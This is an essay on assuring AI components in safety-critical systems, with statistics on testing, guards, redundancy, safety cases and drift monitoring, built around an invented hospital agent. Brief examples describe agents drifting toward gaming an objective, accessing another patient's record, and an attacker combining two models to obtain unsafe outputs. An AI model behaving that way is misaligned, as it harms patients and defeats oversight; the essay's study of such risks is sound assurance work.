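*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) cites a figure of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. A test fleet would have to drive about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision to show that an automated car is at least that good. If the fleet had one collision, it would need to drive about 18.3 million.

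Even a good car could also easily fail the test. One as safe as the benchmark would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing the distance without a collision, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. For aircraft, Sifakis gives the required reliability as about one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. The standards he describes therefore require developers to establish trustworthiness in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider testing alone insufficient for assurance.

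The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each kilometre carries the same risk, and one collision doesn't make another more likely.
- The test routes have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as later use.
- Testers notice every collision and count those whose cause they have since fixed.
- The car and its environment stay the same during the test and afterwards.

The last assumption is the biggest problem for an adaptive component. If 100 test cars each drive 40,000 kilometres a year, they need almost three years to cover 11.5 million kilometres between them. If the maker installs a new version every month, each version drives only about 333,000 kilometres. A month without collisions supports only the claim that the version has at most one collision per 111,000 kilometres, which is about 35 times weaker than the claim the maker wanted to make.

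In 2018, Sifakis objected that Tesla's monthly software updates broke the rules for critical systems, which don't allow changes after a product goes on sale. Aircraft makers, by contrast, stockpiled enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production to avoid certifying a different chip.

Kilometres driven before an update still provide some evidence about the new version. If the update only changes the colour of a dashboard light, they are nearly as informative as before. But the maker needs a separate argument that nothing else has changed, because the earlier driving can't show this. That argument is much harder to make for a retrained model, in which every weight may have changed. Even without an update, gradual changes in traffic or road layouts can make the old figures less informative.

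The hospital faces the same problem with smaller numbers. To show that its agent makes a dangerous recommendation for at most one patient in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 patients with no dangerous recommendations. If it treats 6,000 a year, that takes five years, during which the supplier would have to keep the agent unchanged.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so testers can learn from them sooner. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the pattern of the most severe events in a dataset to estimate events more severe than any recorded there. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

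Testers of a car can record how close, in seconds, each encounter came to a collision. Suppose that in a million kilometres a fleet has 1,000 encounters with a gap below 2 seconds, 100 below 1.5 seconds and 10 below 1 second. The number falls by a factor of ten with each half-second. If this pattern continues, the fleet would have one encounter below half a second and 0.1 at zero, or one collision every 10 million kilometres. The testers can make this estimate without observing a collision, after less than a tenth of the 11.5 million kilometres.

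The estimate depends on the part of the curve with the fewest observations. If the number of encounters fell by a factor of five instead of ten over each of the last two half-seconds, the fleet would have 0.4 collisions per million kilometres, or one every 2.5 million kilometres. Ten encounters below 1 second are too few to distinguish a factor of five from a factor of ten.

The method is weak because it assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, and some collisions have a different cause. If a car's sensors fail to detect a lorry lying across the road, the car drives into it without slowing, and its own log contains no near miss beforehand. Similarly, if the hospital estimated how often help comes too late by extrapolating from slow responses to alerts, the estimate would leave out every patient for whom the model sent no alert.

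### Emergence

Some behaviour appears only when parts work together. Burton and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent if people can't predict it from what they currently know about the parts. Richard and colleagues call it emergent if no one can trace it to a specific component. These definitions can give different answers for a traffic jam that forms without an accident. The jam doesn't come from any particular car, but traffic engineers can predict roughly how dense traffic must be for such jams to form.

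Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. They also imagine a military planning system whose agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume that the same forces will be in different places. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the conflict.

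Testing the whole assembly is necessary but may not be enough, because variation between runs can hide a design's effect. According to a survey that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than that variation.

These difficulties suggest an argument that nobody can assure a system with emergent behaviour, because assurance requires prediction and nobody can predict emergent behaviour.

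Under Burton and colleagues' definition, whether the first premise is true depends on what people know at the time. Once testers know that two safe models can be unsafe together, they can look for the problem in other combinations, and behaviour that they learn to predict is no longer emergent. A hospital that has to approve an agent now can't use knowledge that people will gain later, but it has reason to watch for surprises and reopen an approval when one occurs.

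The argument also applies beyond AI. A hospital without any learned components still has surprises that nobody could trace to one nurse or machine. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) links much of the difficulty of assuring automated vehicles to the open world in which they drive. It suggests treating assurance uncertainty, the lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid, as a form of residual risk. Somebody then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, as hospitals already do for surgery.

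The second premise is false for some claims. Nobody can forecast the hundredth result of repeatedly applying the rule 4x(1 − x) to a rounded starting value between 0 and 1, but anyone can prove that it will also lie between 0 and 1, because x(1 − x) stays between 0 and a quarter. Similarly, if an agent has no means of sending a prescription, the hospital can establish, without forecasting what the agent will do, that it will never prescribe a drug. Richard and colleagues make the general point that formal methods can test limits on behaviour without listing every possible behaviour.

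Such a limit is strongest when ordinary software outside the model, such as a guard, enforces it. If the hospital instead relies on the agent to obey an instruction, it can only estimate how often the agent will disobey. To claim that the agent obeys at least 99.9 per cent of the time, the hospital needs about 3,000 representative trials without a violation, and it must repeat the trials when the agent changes.

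Limits also leave many outcomes uncertain. An agent that never prescribes a drug may still overlook a dying patient, so the hospital can rule out certain harms but has only statistical evidence that patients get help. Harm can also occur when every agent stays within its limit. Suppose 20 wards each have an agent that may request up to five urgent scans an hour, and the scanner can handle 12 an hour. On a bad night the agents could request 100 scans in an hour, and the sickest patient might wait behind dozens of others.

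The hospital could prevent this by limiting the total and ranking the requests, because it owns the scanner and can see the whole queue. It couldn't do the same for an ambulance service that it shares with five other hospitals, each with its own agents and limits.

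## Assurance arguments for components without complete specifications

The hospital can prove that its agent will never prescribe a drug, but it can only estimate how often the agent will overlook a dying patient. Its assurance case has to use both the proof and the estimate to justify using the agent on the wards. This requires an argument for why test results are evidence about future patients.

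Some assurance cases omit the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a framework for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability. The test result is the same either way, so the case needs an argument about how the testers worked.

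### Four principles and one more

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies four principles shared by the software safety standards for aircraft, railways, cars and other industries, and a fifth, numbered "4+1", that governs how much confidence each of the four requires. The right-hand column applies the principles to the hospital.

| Principle | What developers must do | Difficulty with the hospital's model |
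|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards in the wider system. | The supplier discovers some of the model's failings only after training it. |
| 2 | Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail. | Training examples replace much of the detail, and nobody can check line by line that they preserve the doctors' intent. |
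| 3 | Show that the software satisfies the requirements. | Tests give a success rate on past patients, some of whom have the wrong label. |
| 4 | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements missed. | Hardly anything in the model's weights traces back to a requirement. |
| 4+1 | Match the confidence in the first four to the software's contribution to risk. | Assessors can't easily tell how much confidence a good test score adds. |

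Key bounce, a fault in infusion pumps, illustrates the first principle. The software reads one key press as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may deliver 100. A general requirement for correct software wouldn't lead anyone to look for this fault, so Hawkins and colleagues want requirements that describe specific failures. The hospital can write such a requirement for a missing blood pressure reading because it already knows about that failure.

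The fourth principle covers failures like one on a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software, as specified, ignored it and used a backup. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first accelerometer, because restarting the unit had erased the record of that accelerometer's fault. The pilot had to disengage the autopilot to return safely.

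Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related duty to show that any code not required by the specification is harmless. Their example is a software library that engineers install whole when they need only its trigonometry functions. A large language model is an extreme case. The hospital wants its agent to read notes and order tests, but the underlying model can also write code and imitate a consultant's letters.

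Burton and colleagues trace the gaps in assuring autonomous AI systems to uncertainty in the assurance arguments. They propose extending conventional methods and expect that combining extensions will reduce the gaps, though it may not close them.

Some developers who lack a complete specification compare the new system with an old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI systems have no stable "right answer" to test against, so developers claim only that the systems are no worse than a baseline. The baseline is often a human or automated process that nobody certified. The hospital could show that its model misses no more patients than the paper charts did, but the charts may have missed too many.

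### What established tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions about the thing under test that underlie their 240 documented testing practices, and sorted them into four groups. The hospital examples are invented.

| Group | Assumption | How the hospital's agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes. | Postponing a scan is harmless for a sore knee and dangerous for a suspected brain bleed. |
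| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance. | The agent decides which letters to open. |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and services stay within a known set. | The record company adds a link to the pharmacy. |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. | Notes from one trial influence the next. |
| Stability | Evidence stays informative until somebody declares a change. | The agent's memory fills up under the same version number. |
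| Stability | The objective stays fixed. | An agent told to shorten waiting times starts to favour patients who are quick to treat. |
| Composability | A component's behaviour in tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the system. | Two agents that work well alone compete for the same scanner. |
| Supervisability | A human operator can understand the system and intervene in time. | A nurse has ten seconds to approve each request. |

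The first assumption lets ordinary testing use far fewer tests. Testers can't try every input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one from each group. In one of Richard and colleagues' military scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit that is changing support areas and another unit that is protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A tester who classes both moves as "reassign a unit" might test only the maintenance unit's move, which is harmless.

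The sixth assumption is hard to check even when testers know it may fail. Commanders want an agent to change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but not to act on a misreading of their intent. Richard and colleagues find no established criterion for distinguishing the two.

They conclude that the claims and the evidence can both remain sound while the argument connecting them weakens. Suppose that in January the hospital's agent handles 480 of 500 test patients correctly, and the hospital claims that it will handle at least 90 per cent of ward patients correctly. The claim is clear and the count is undisputed, but the argument also depends on the agent having similar patients, the same tools and much the same memory on the wards. If those conditions don't hold, testing another 5,000 patients in the same way won't repair the argument, although an auditor could still confirm that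 the hospital had completed every required test.

Richard and colleagues think that four narrower kinds of claim remain possible if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent works within a bounded mission. At the hospital, it might handle only adults on three wards, using five named tools.
- The agent reaches its results by an acceptable path. An agent that books the right scan after opening another patient's record would fail, although a test of the outcome alone would pass it.
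- Software enforces certain limits while the agent runs, for instance by blocking a second urgent request for the same patient.
- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. They might report that it recommended an urgent review in 94 to 98 of every 100 repetitions of a case.

The hospital can see from these claims which uses it has evidence for and what remains uncertain in each, but the claims together don't establish that the agent is safe. Richard and colleagues assess claims only for the first three groups and leave supervisability, which depends on the operators as much as on the agent, for later research.

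The researchers studied only public documents, so they may have missed better methods already used in classified programmes. They used a dozen interviews to help interpret the documents, but chose the interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments, so their analysis explains why an inference could fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

The research literature has a similar imbalance. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. They classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14, about 5 per cent, as mainly about whether validity lasts over time, although one of their search queries specifically targeted drift.

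One person screened the records, and the study counts papers without judging their quality, although a single good method for checking an agent's memory could matter more than a dozen benchmarks. The criteria also excluded models that produce an answer in a single step, so much of the research on how ordinary frozen models age was not counted. Despite these limits, a hospital will find much less published work on keeping evidence about an agent up to date than on measuring what the agent can do today.

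### Guarding the component or trusting it

Engineers who can't fully understand a component can argue in two ways that the system around it is safe. They can surround the component with guards, which are simpler parts that check its behaviour and intervene, or they can collect reasons to trust the component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives and treat them as the ends of a spectrum.

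The hospital could guard its warning model with a short program that alerts a nurse whenever pulse, blood pressure or oxygen crosses a fixed limit. Engineers can specify and verify that program completely. If the learned model misses a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed, the program still alerts a nurse, so the assurance argument for that patient doesn't depend on the model.

A guard can only act on what it can detect. As an example of a good guard, Bloomfield and Rushby describe one that keeps a drone inside a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation supplies the drone's position, and conventional guidance takes over if the drone strays. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded". A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because a program that checks whether a turn is safe needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from another learned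 component.

In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's actions against the software's model of the road would have had the same error.

One option is to give the guard its own crude sensors, as in automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard would catch more hazards but would also brake more often when there was no hazard. The hospital's fixed limits have the same trade-off, and they can't detect a patient whose readings look normal but who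 has turned grey and quiet.

Changing a component's job is sometimes easier than improving its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. The hospital could similarly let its agent change only the order in which nurses visit patients, with a fixed limit on how long anyone waits. A mistake could still delay help, but only up to that limit.

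Nuclear power stations use layers of protection. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. The safety guarantee rests on the shutdown system alone, but the limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of expensive and disruptive shutdowns. Similarly, the hospital could put a second learned model between the first model and the fixed limits. The strict safety argument would rely only on the limits, but nurses would have fewer last-minute emergencies.

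Several research groups propose that developers of self-driving cars argue for trust in the component itself by defining what it must detect, identifying the hazards, and assembling training data that cover them. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby welcomed this as good practice but did not think it provided enough assurance. Changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a classifier change its answer. Methods that guarantee stable answers worked only for fairly simple systems, and even then didn't show that the answers were right.

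Another advantage of guards built by conventional methods is that they can need less testing. If engineers know nothing else about a system, one that has run for n hours without failure has about an even chance of running another n. But if they already have strong reasons to think it free of dangerous faults, say with 95 per cent confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely, according to a statistical result that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. A 10,000-hour test could then support a first year of 100,000 hours of operation, or roughly 11 copies running continuously, and that year's experience would support a larger fleet the next year. A learned component may not qualify for this tenfold gain without an equally strong prior argument.

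### Three models and a vote

Redundancy also seems to offer safety without understanding. Suppose the hospital runs three warning models, each of which misses one deteriorating patient in 1,000, and alerts a nurse when at least two of them agree. The system fails when two or more models miss the same patient. If p is the failure rate of each and the failures are independent, the chance of that is

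3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 in a million.

If 5 per cent of each model's failures affect all three models at once, these shared failures alone occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add 3 × 0.00095², or just under 3 in a million, for a total of about 53 in a million.

| Share of failures common to all three models | System failures per million deteriorating patients |
|---|---|
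| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 53 |
| 20% | 202 |

At 5 per cent, halving the models' separate failures would reduce the total only from 53 to 51, because most of the failures are shared. The hospital would do better to look for what the models have in common. Even models from three different companies may all miss the patients whom doctors used to miss, if all three companies used transfer to intensive care as the sign of deterioration.

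Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable together than alone, but they object to multiplying the failure rates, because some situations are hard for every component. They mention a case in San Francisco where a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car, and ask whether any training set would have included that.

The hospital can't settle the question by counting either. It would need 60,000 deteriorating patients without a joint miss to show, by the zero-failure calculation, that joint misses occur in no more than 50 such patients per million. That would take a century at 600 deteriorating patients a year.

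The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from how engineers built the channels. The reactor at Sizewell B in England has one computerised protection system and one hard-wired one. The two technologies fail independently enough that, under the 4+1 principle, engineers could accept less confidence in the computerised system than if it had stood alone. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no such second system, and losing it could mean losing control of the aircraft, so it needed the highest level of assurance, including mathematical proofs. In the hospital, a learned model and a fixed blood-pressure limit resemble the Sizewell pair more closely than three learned models do, although the model and the limit still depend on the same monitor.

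### What a recall of 99.5 per cent supports

Recall is the share of real cases that a component detects. Suppose a safety standard requires recall of at least 98 per cent, and a component detects 39,800 of 40,000 real cases in testing, a recall of 99.5 per cent. Sampling error can't account for the 1.5-point margin, since the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 99.43 to 99.57 per cent.

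The figure also depends on whether the labels are right and the test cases are representative. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate performance. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, the three shares are

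belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With 40,000 tests, the uncertainty is only 0.00005. An assessor who has doubts about the labels and data then moves some weight from belief and disbelief to uncertainty. Suppose the doubts are worth 1.5 per cent in total. If the assessor counts the uncertain share as half success and half failure, the expected recall becomes

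0.985 × 99.5% + 0.015 × 50% = 98.76%.

This is still above the target, but an uncertainty of 0.015 is what the formula would give for only about 131 tests, so the range of plausible values is now much wider. The assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that recall is above about 96.9 per cent, so the component no longer meets the 98 per cent target at that level of confidence. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would hardly change this, because the remaining doubt concerns the labels and data.

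*Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, an account of the method by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a similar drop. A measured recall of 98 per cent falls to a conservative estimate of 96, and then to about 95 when the estimate accounts for the model's calibration. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the formulas to a component that detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then increased the uncertainty because they didn't know enough about the quality of the dataset.

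The method makes doubts visible, but somebody still has to choose their size. If the assessor in the first example had put them at 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5, the lower bound would have been about 98.4 per cent and the component would have passed. A supplier who wants approval has a reason to prefer the smaller number. The target also has to be justified, and Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how to choose a target that shows the system meets its safety requirement.

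### Building doubts into the case

A recall figure describes one component, while SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method developed at the University of York, is used to argue about the whole system. Assessors first describe where and how people will use the system, then identify hazardous situations and decide how the system should operate to avoid them. They derive safety requirements from this analysis and check that the design preserves them. They also consider what happens when the system leaves its operating domain.

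At the hospital, a hazardous situation might be a patient who gets worse at night when nobody has recorded their blood pressure for five hours. The safe way of operating could be to use alerts only in addition to the routine rounds. Requirements for the nurses, the network and the model follow from that decision, and the model may need lower recall than if it replaced the rounds.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* lists SACE as one of three York methods behind the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). The others are AMLAS, for learned components, and PRAISE, for ethics. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine the three into a safety case for the whole system. This structure makes it harder to overlook the nurse or the network, but it does not fill gaps in the evidence.

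Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, Assurance 2.0, concentrates on testing the argument. In this approach, each step from evidence to claim should rely on an established theory of why that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim. People should attack the case as well as defend it, and record their objections in it. The finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no new information that anyone can reasonably expect would overturn it.

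The invented table below shows how the hospital might record objections to the claim that its model flags 80 per cent of emergency transfers two hours ahead.

| Objection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier tested the model on other hospitals' patients. | The hospital runs it silently for three months and compares its scores with its own transfers. | Answered for the three wards |
| Transfer doesn't capture every patient who deteriorated. | Two doctors review 200 records of patients who stayed on the wards and find six whom staff had overlooked. The model flagged two of them. | Upheld, so the claim can't cover overlooked patients |
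| Nurses who see the scores may prevent some transfers. | The silent trial can't test this. | Open until the model is in use |

The second objection narrows the claim, and the third leaves a doubt that somebody has to accept openly or reject. "Indefeasible" is a demanding standard for an adaptive component, because the supplier's next update is new information that everyone expects. The hospital can come closer to meeting that standard by limiting the claim to one version of the model and a stated period.

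### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually start with the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe and then look for support. Critics say this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to overlook the rest. The writers often work for the organisation that wants to use the system, which makes the temptation stronger.

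Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, argues that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues report that safety engineers have long had a similar worry about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the organisation had already decided to do.

A large number of test results can hide this problem. Suppose an assessor thinks the hospital's model is equally likely to be good or poor. Suppose also that a good model would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 90 per cent. A pass then raises the probability that the model is good from 50 to only 51 per cent, and ten passes in independent tests of this kind raise it to 63 per cent. One pass in a test that a good model would pass 95 per cent of the time and a poor one only 10 per cent raises it to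 90 per cent. An author who wants the model to look good has a strong incentive to choose the first kind of test, because even a poor model would probably pass it and ten results look more impressive than one.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case runs through a system's whole life, so engineers start it before the product exists. They compare this with aircraft engines, whose safety depends on decisions made throughout design as well as on tests before release. In their view, many safety cases for advanced AI come too late, when developers have finished the model and only need to justify releasing it. By then, an objection can delay the release but is unlikely to change how the developers trained the model.

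This explains why some cases are better than others, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. If organisations under pressure regularly turn safety cases into paperwork, that is a reason to doubt the method in practice, even if experts would apply it properly. Feakins and colleagues are also defending their own field, and Habli co-authored both the 4+1 principles and the BIG argument. Comparing similar decisions made with and without a safety case would provide better evidence for either side.

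Greenblatt's alternative has the same problem. A hospital that only collects evidence still has to decide which results matter and whether they apply to its own wards. If it doesn't write down its reasoning, the same bias can affect the decision and will be harder for outsiders to detect.

Recording objections is a more direct remedy, because reviewers can check the record for missing doubts. It works only if somebody has a reason to find serious objections. A supplier's team could fill the table with objections it has already answered and leave out the one about overlooked patients. The doctors who reviewed the 200 records were better placed to raise that objection, because they had no product to sell and would have to treat the patients the model missed.

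## Keeping assurance valid as the system changes

The hospital's assurance case can cover one version of the warning model for a stated period. When the supplier installs another version or the period ends, somebody has to decide again whether nurses may rely on the alerts. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to use such a system as a "continuing act".

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into a framework for the US Department of Defense. Under the framework, assurance covers a system only while it operates within its defined scope. A project prepares for assurance, establishes it and maintains it, retesting the system at intervals or after particular events. If this maintenance stops, the declaration of assurance no longer holds. The framework leaves many details open, including how developers should assess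 risks.

### One turn of the cycle

The hospital starts with its list of assumptions and the monitor that checks each one. It adds an expiry condition, a date or event after which the old evidence no longer counts. The figures here are invented.

| Assumption | Monitor | The evidence expires when | Until somebody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the silent trial. | Weekly comparison of ages and readings | The share of patients over 80 rises by ten points, or a year passes. | Nurses also score patients by hand. |
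| The model flags 80% of emergency transfers. | Doctors' review of transfers | A statistical test shows a fall, or a new version arrives. | The hospital goes back to the previous version. |
| Nurses answer 90% of alerts within ten minutes. | Handset log | The share stays below 80% for two weeks. | The ward makes its routine rounds more frequent. |
| All readings come from the tested type of monitor. | Equipment register | A ward receives another type. | Scores stop on that ward. |

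The last column matters most because if the model keeps running after its evidence expires, the expiry date is only a reminder that a busy manager can ignore. Switching the alerts off every time would seem safer, but patients would lose a warning system that may still work. The hospital therefore has to choose a fallback for each assumption before release.

The hospital then releases the model to a narrow operating domain, such as the surgical ward during the day, when more doctors are nearby. A narrow release limits the damage from an unforeseen fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty 2024 file to one computer in a hundred, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

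A small release, however, produces little evidence about rare events. Suppose the surgical ward has 20 emergency transfers in three months and the model flags 16. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. Evidence about sensitivity therefore has to come mostly from a silent trial on all three wards. The first release can still show whether alerts reach the handsets, whether readings arrive in the right units and whether nurses respond, because these things happen many times a day.

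After three months, the hospital compares the field data with the claim and uses rules it wrote in advance to decide whether to widen the release, restrict it or withdraw the model. Good daytime results in surgery don't show that night nurses on the ward for older people can answer alerts in time, so each wider release needs evidence about the conditions it adds.

Withdrawal is harder for an agent with a memory. If the hospital restores an earlier version of the software, the agent still has its notes. If the hospital restores last month's notes, it removes the wrong note but also loses the allergy record the agent added yesterday. Richard and colleagues describe research methods that trace which summaries, copies and actions came from a wrong note and then repair them. These methods take time, and the agent can do further damage before the correction reaches every copy.

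The cycle's weakest point is the choice of thresholds. Richard and colleagues do not specify how large a change in behaviour should lead to retesting, a return to the old version or retirement. The ten points and two weeks in the table are judgements, and another hospital could justify different ones.

### Four kinds of monitor

An input monitor compares the data reaching the model with the data it was trained on. It can react the same day, without waiting for patient outcomes. One technique, LMD, hides part of an image and uses a model trained on familiar images to fill the gap. If the filled-in part differs greatly from the original, the image is probably unfamiliar.

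Flehmig and colleagues point out that such an alarm doesn't show what effect the unfamiliar input will have. Frailer patients might set it off every day even if the model performs well on them, and staff would learn to ignore it. The alarm may also fail to go off when the readings look normal but the right answers have changed, as they did when doctors redefined sepsis. Flehmig and colleagues suggest adding a display of the AI system's internal workings, so that a human operator can tell a failure from a successful adaptation. That would help only if the operator had the time and knowledge to interpret the display.

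Behaviour monitors track what a system does, which for an agent includes which tools it uses, in what order and how often. Testers first measure how much the agent's behaviour normally varies by running the same tasks repeatedly with the version, settings, tools and starting memory held fixed. Software then compares the agent's behaviour in each new period with that baseline. Richard and colleagues find that current monitoring practice is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour.

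A monitor can miss a slow change if its baseline moves. Suppose it raises an alarm when an agent requests 10 per cent more scans than in the previous month. If requests rise by 5 per cent every month, the alarm never sounds, although after a year the agent requests 80 per cent more scans than at the start. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing a moving baseline with a fixed one. Even a perfect monitor of behaviour would miss the problem if the patients changed while the agent behaved exactly as it did in January. It also can't show whether a change in behaviour was for the better.

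A conditions-of-use monitor checks the limits of the operating domain, such as night staffing, the type of equipment and who has access to the scores. It can stop the hospital from relying on evidence in a situation the evidence never covered. But it checks only the conditions somebody thought of, and the model can fail while all of them hold.

Only outcome monitoring measures whether patients get help in time, which is what the hospital cares about. Its results arrive late, and treatment can distort them.

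### How long a fall in sensitivity goes unnoticed

Suppose the model's sensitivity drops from 80 to 70 per cent. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when sensitivity is still 80 per cent, and that detects the drop 80 per cent of the time when it is real. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 109.

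The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 per cent. The hospital would collect data on 109 patients who deteriorated and raise the alarm if the model had flagged 80 or fewer of them. It would expect a model that still worked as claimed to flag about 87, and one whose performance had dropped to flag about 76.

If doctors can confirm ten true cases a week, this takes 11 weeks. By then the model has missed about 11 more patients than it would have at 80 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger fall.

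| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | True cases needed | Weeks at ten a week | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 419 | 42 | 21 |
| 70% | 109 | 11 | 11 |
| 60% | 29 | 3 | 6 |

The smallest fall in performance affects the most patients before the test detects it, because the evidence builds up so slowly. A hospital that worries only about sudden collapses would be looking for the failures that are easiest to detect.

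The real wait could easily be longer. The calculation assumes that the fall happens just as counting starts, but if it happens halfway through, the good weeks before it would partly hide it. If the fall affects only the ward for older people and that ward has a third of the cases, the wait is about 33 weeks. Testing more often also raises the risk of false alarms. Even with one test every 11 weeks, a model that is working normally would cause at least one false alarm in about one year out of five. Statistical methods designed for continuous checking can find large falls sooner, but they can't give a firm answer from only a few patients.

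### When treatment hides the outcome

The calculation also assumes that the hospital can tell who was going to deteriorate. Once nurses act on the alerts, it often can't.

Suppose 100 patients would need an emergency transfer if nobody intervened, and the model flags 80 of them. Nurses treat those 80 early, and half of them no longer need the transfer. The records then show 60 transfers, of which the model flagged 40, so its apparent sensitivity is 67 per cent instead of 80. The 40 patients who avoided a transfer look like false alarms, so a monitor based on transfers would make a successful model appear to have failed.

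If the nurses then stop answering alerts, all 100 patients need a transfer. The model has flagged 80 of them, so worse care raises its apparent sensitivity back to 80 per cent.

One remedy is for doctors to review a sample of records without seeing the scores and judge which patients, including those who recovered, were deteriorating. This is slow, and the reviewers will sometimes disagree. They may also guess from the treatment that an alert sounded.

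Withholding alerts at random from a small share of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but it would leave those patients without a warning the hospital believes is useful, which is hard to justify outside an approved trial. A staged release is a compromise. Wards still waiting for the model can serve as a comparison for a few months, though a rougher one because their patients and staff are different.

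In the example, the hospital's overall count of late rescues would also have given the right signal, because it would have risen when the nurses stopped responding.

### Leading indicators

A leading indicator signals rising risk before harm occurs. The hospital could track how quickly nurses answer alerts, how many blood pressure readings are missing, or how often the learned model and a simple fixed limit give different results.

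These indicators reveal changes sooner because they are based on common events. Suppose nurses normally answer 90 per cent of alerts within ten minutes, and the share drops to 80. With the same error rates as before, the hospital needs about 69 alerts to detect the drop. If the model sends 235 alerts a month, detection takes about nine days, compared with 11 weeks for the fall in sensitivity.

Using response speed as an indicator assumes that slow responses lead to harm. The hospital can check whether months with slow responses also had more late rescues, but late rescues are rare, so this could take years. People can also satisfy the indicator without reducing the risk. If managers criticise wards for slow responses, nurses may press "acknowledge" in the corridor and see the patient later.

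Some indicators are ambiguous from the start. In one of Richard and colleagues' military scenarios, officers approve an agent's proposals to reassign units. The approval rate rises both when the agent improves and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues want organisations to measure how often operators reject recommendations and record why. At the hospital, a month without rejections would be a reason to look more closely at what the nurses are doing.

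### Change-control plans in the United States

Monitoring helps a hospital find changes that nobody declared. Regulators can agree the rules in advance for changes that a manufacturer intends to make. In December 2022 the US Congress changed the law so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a change-control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

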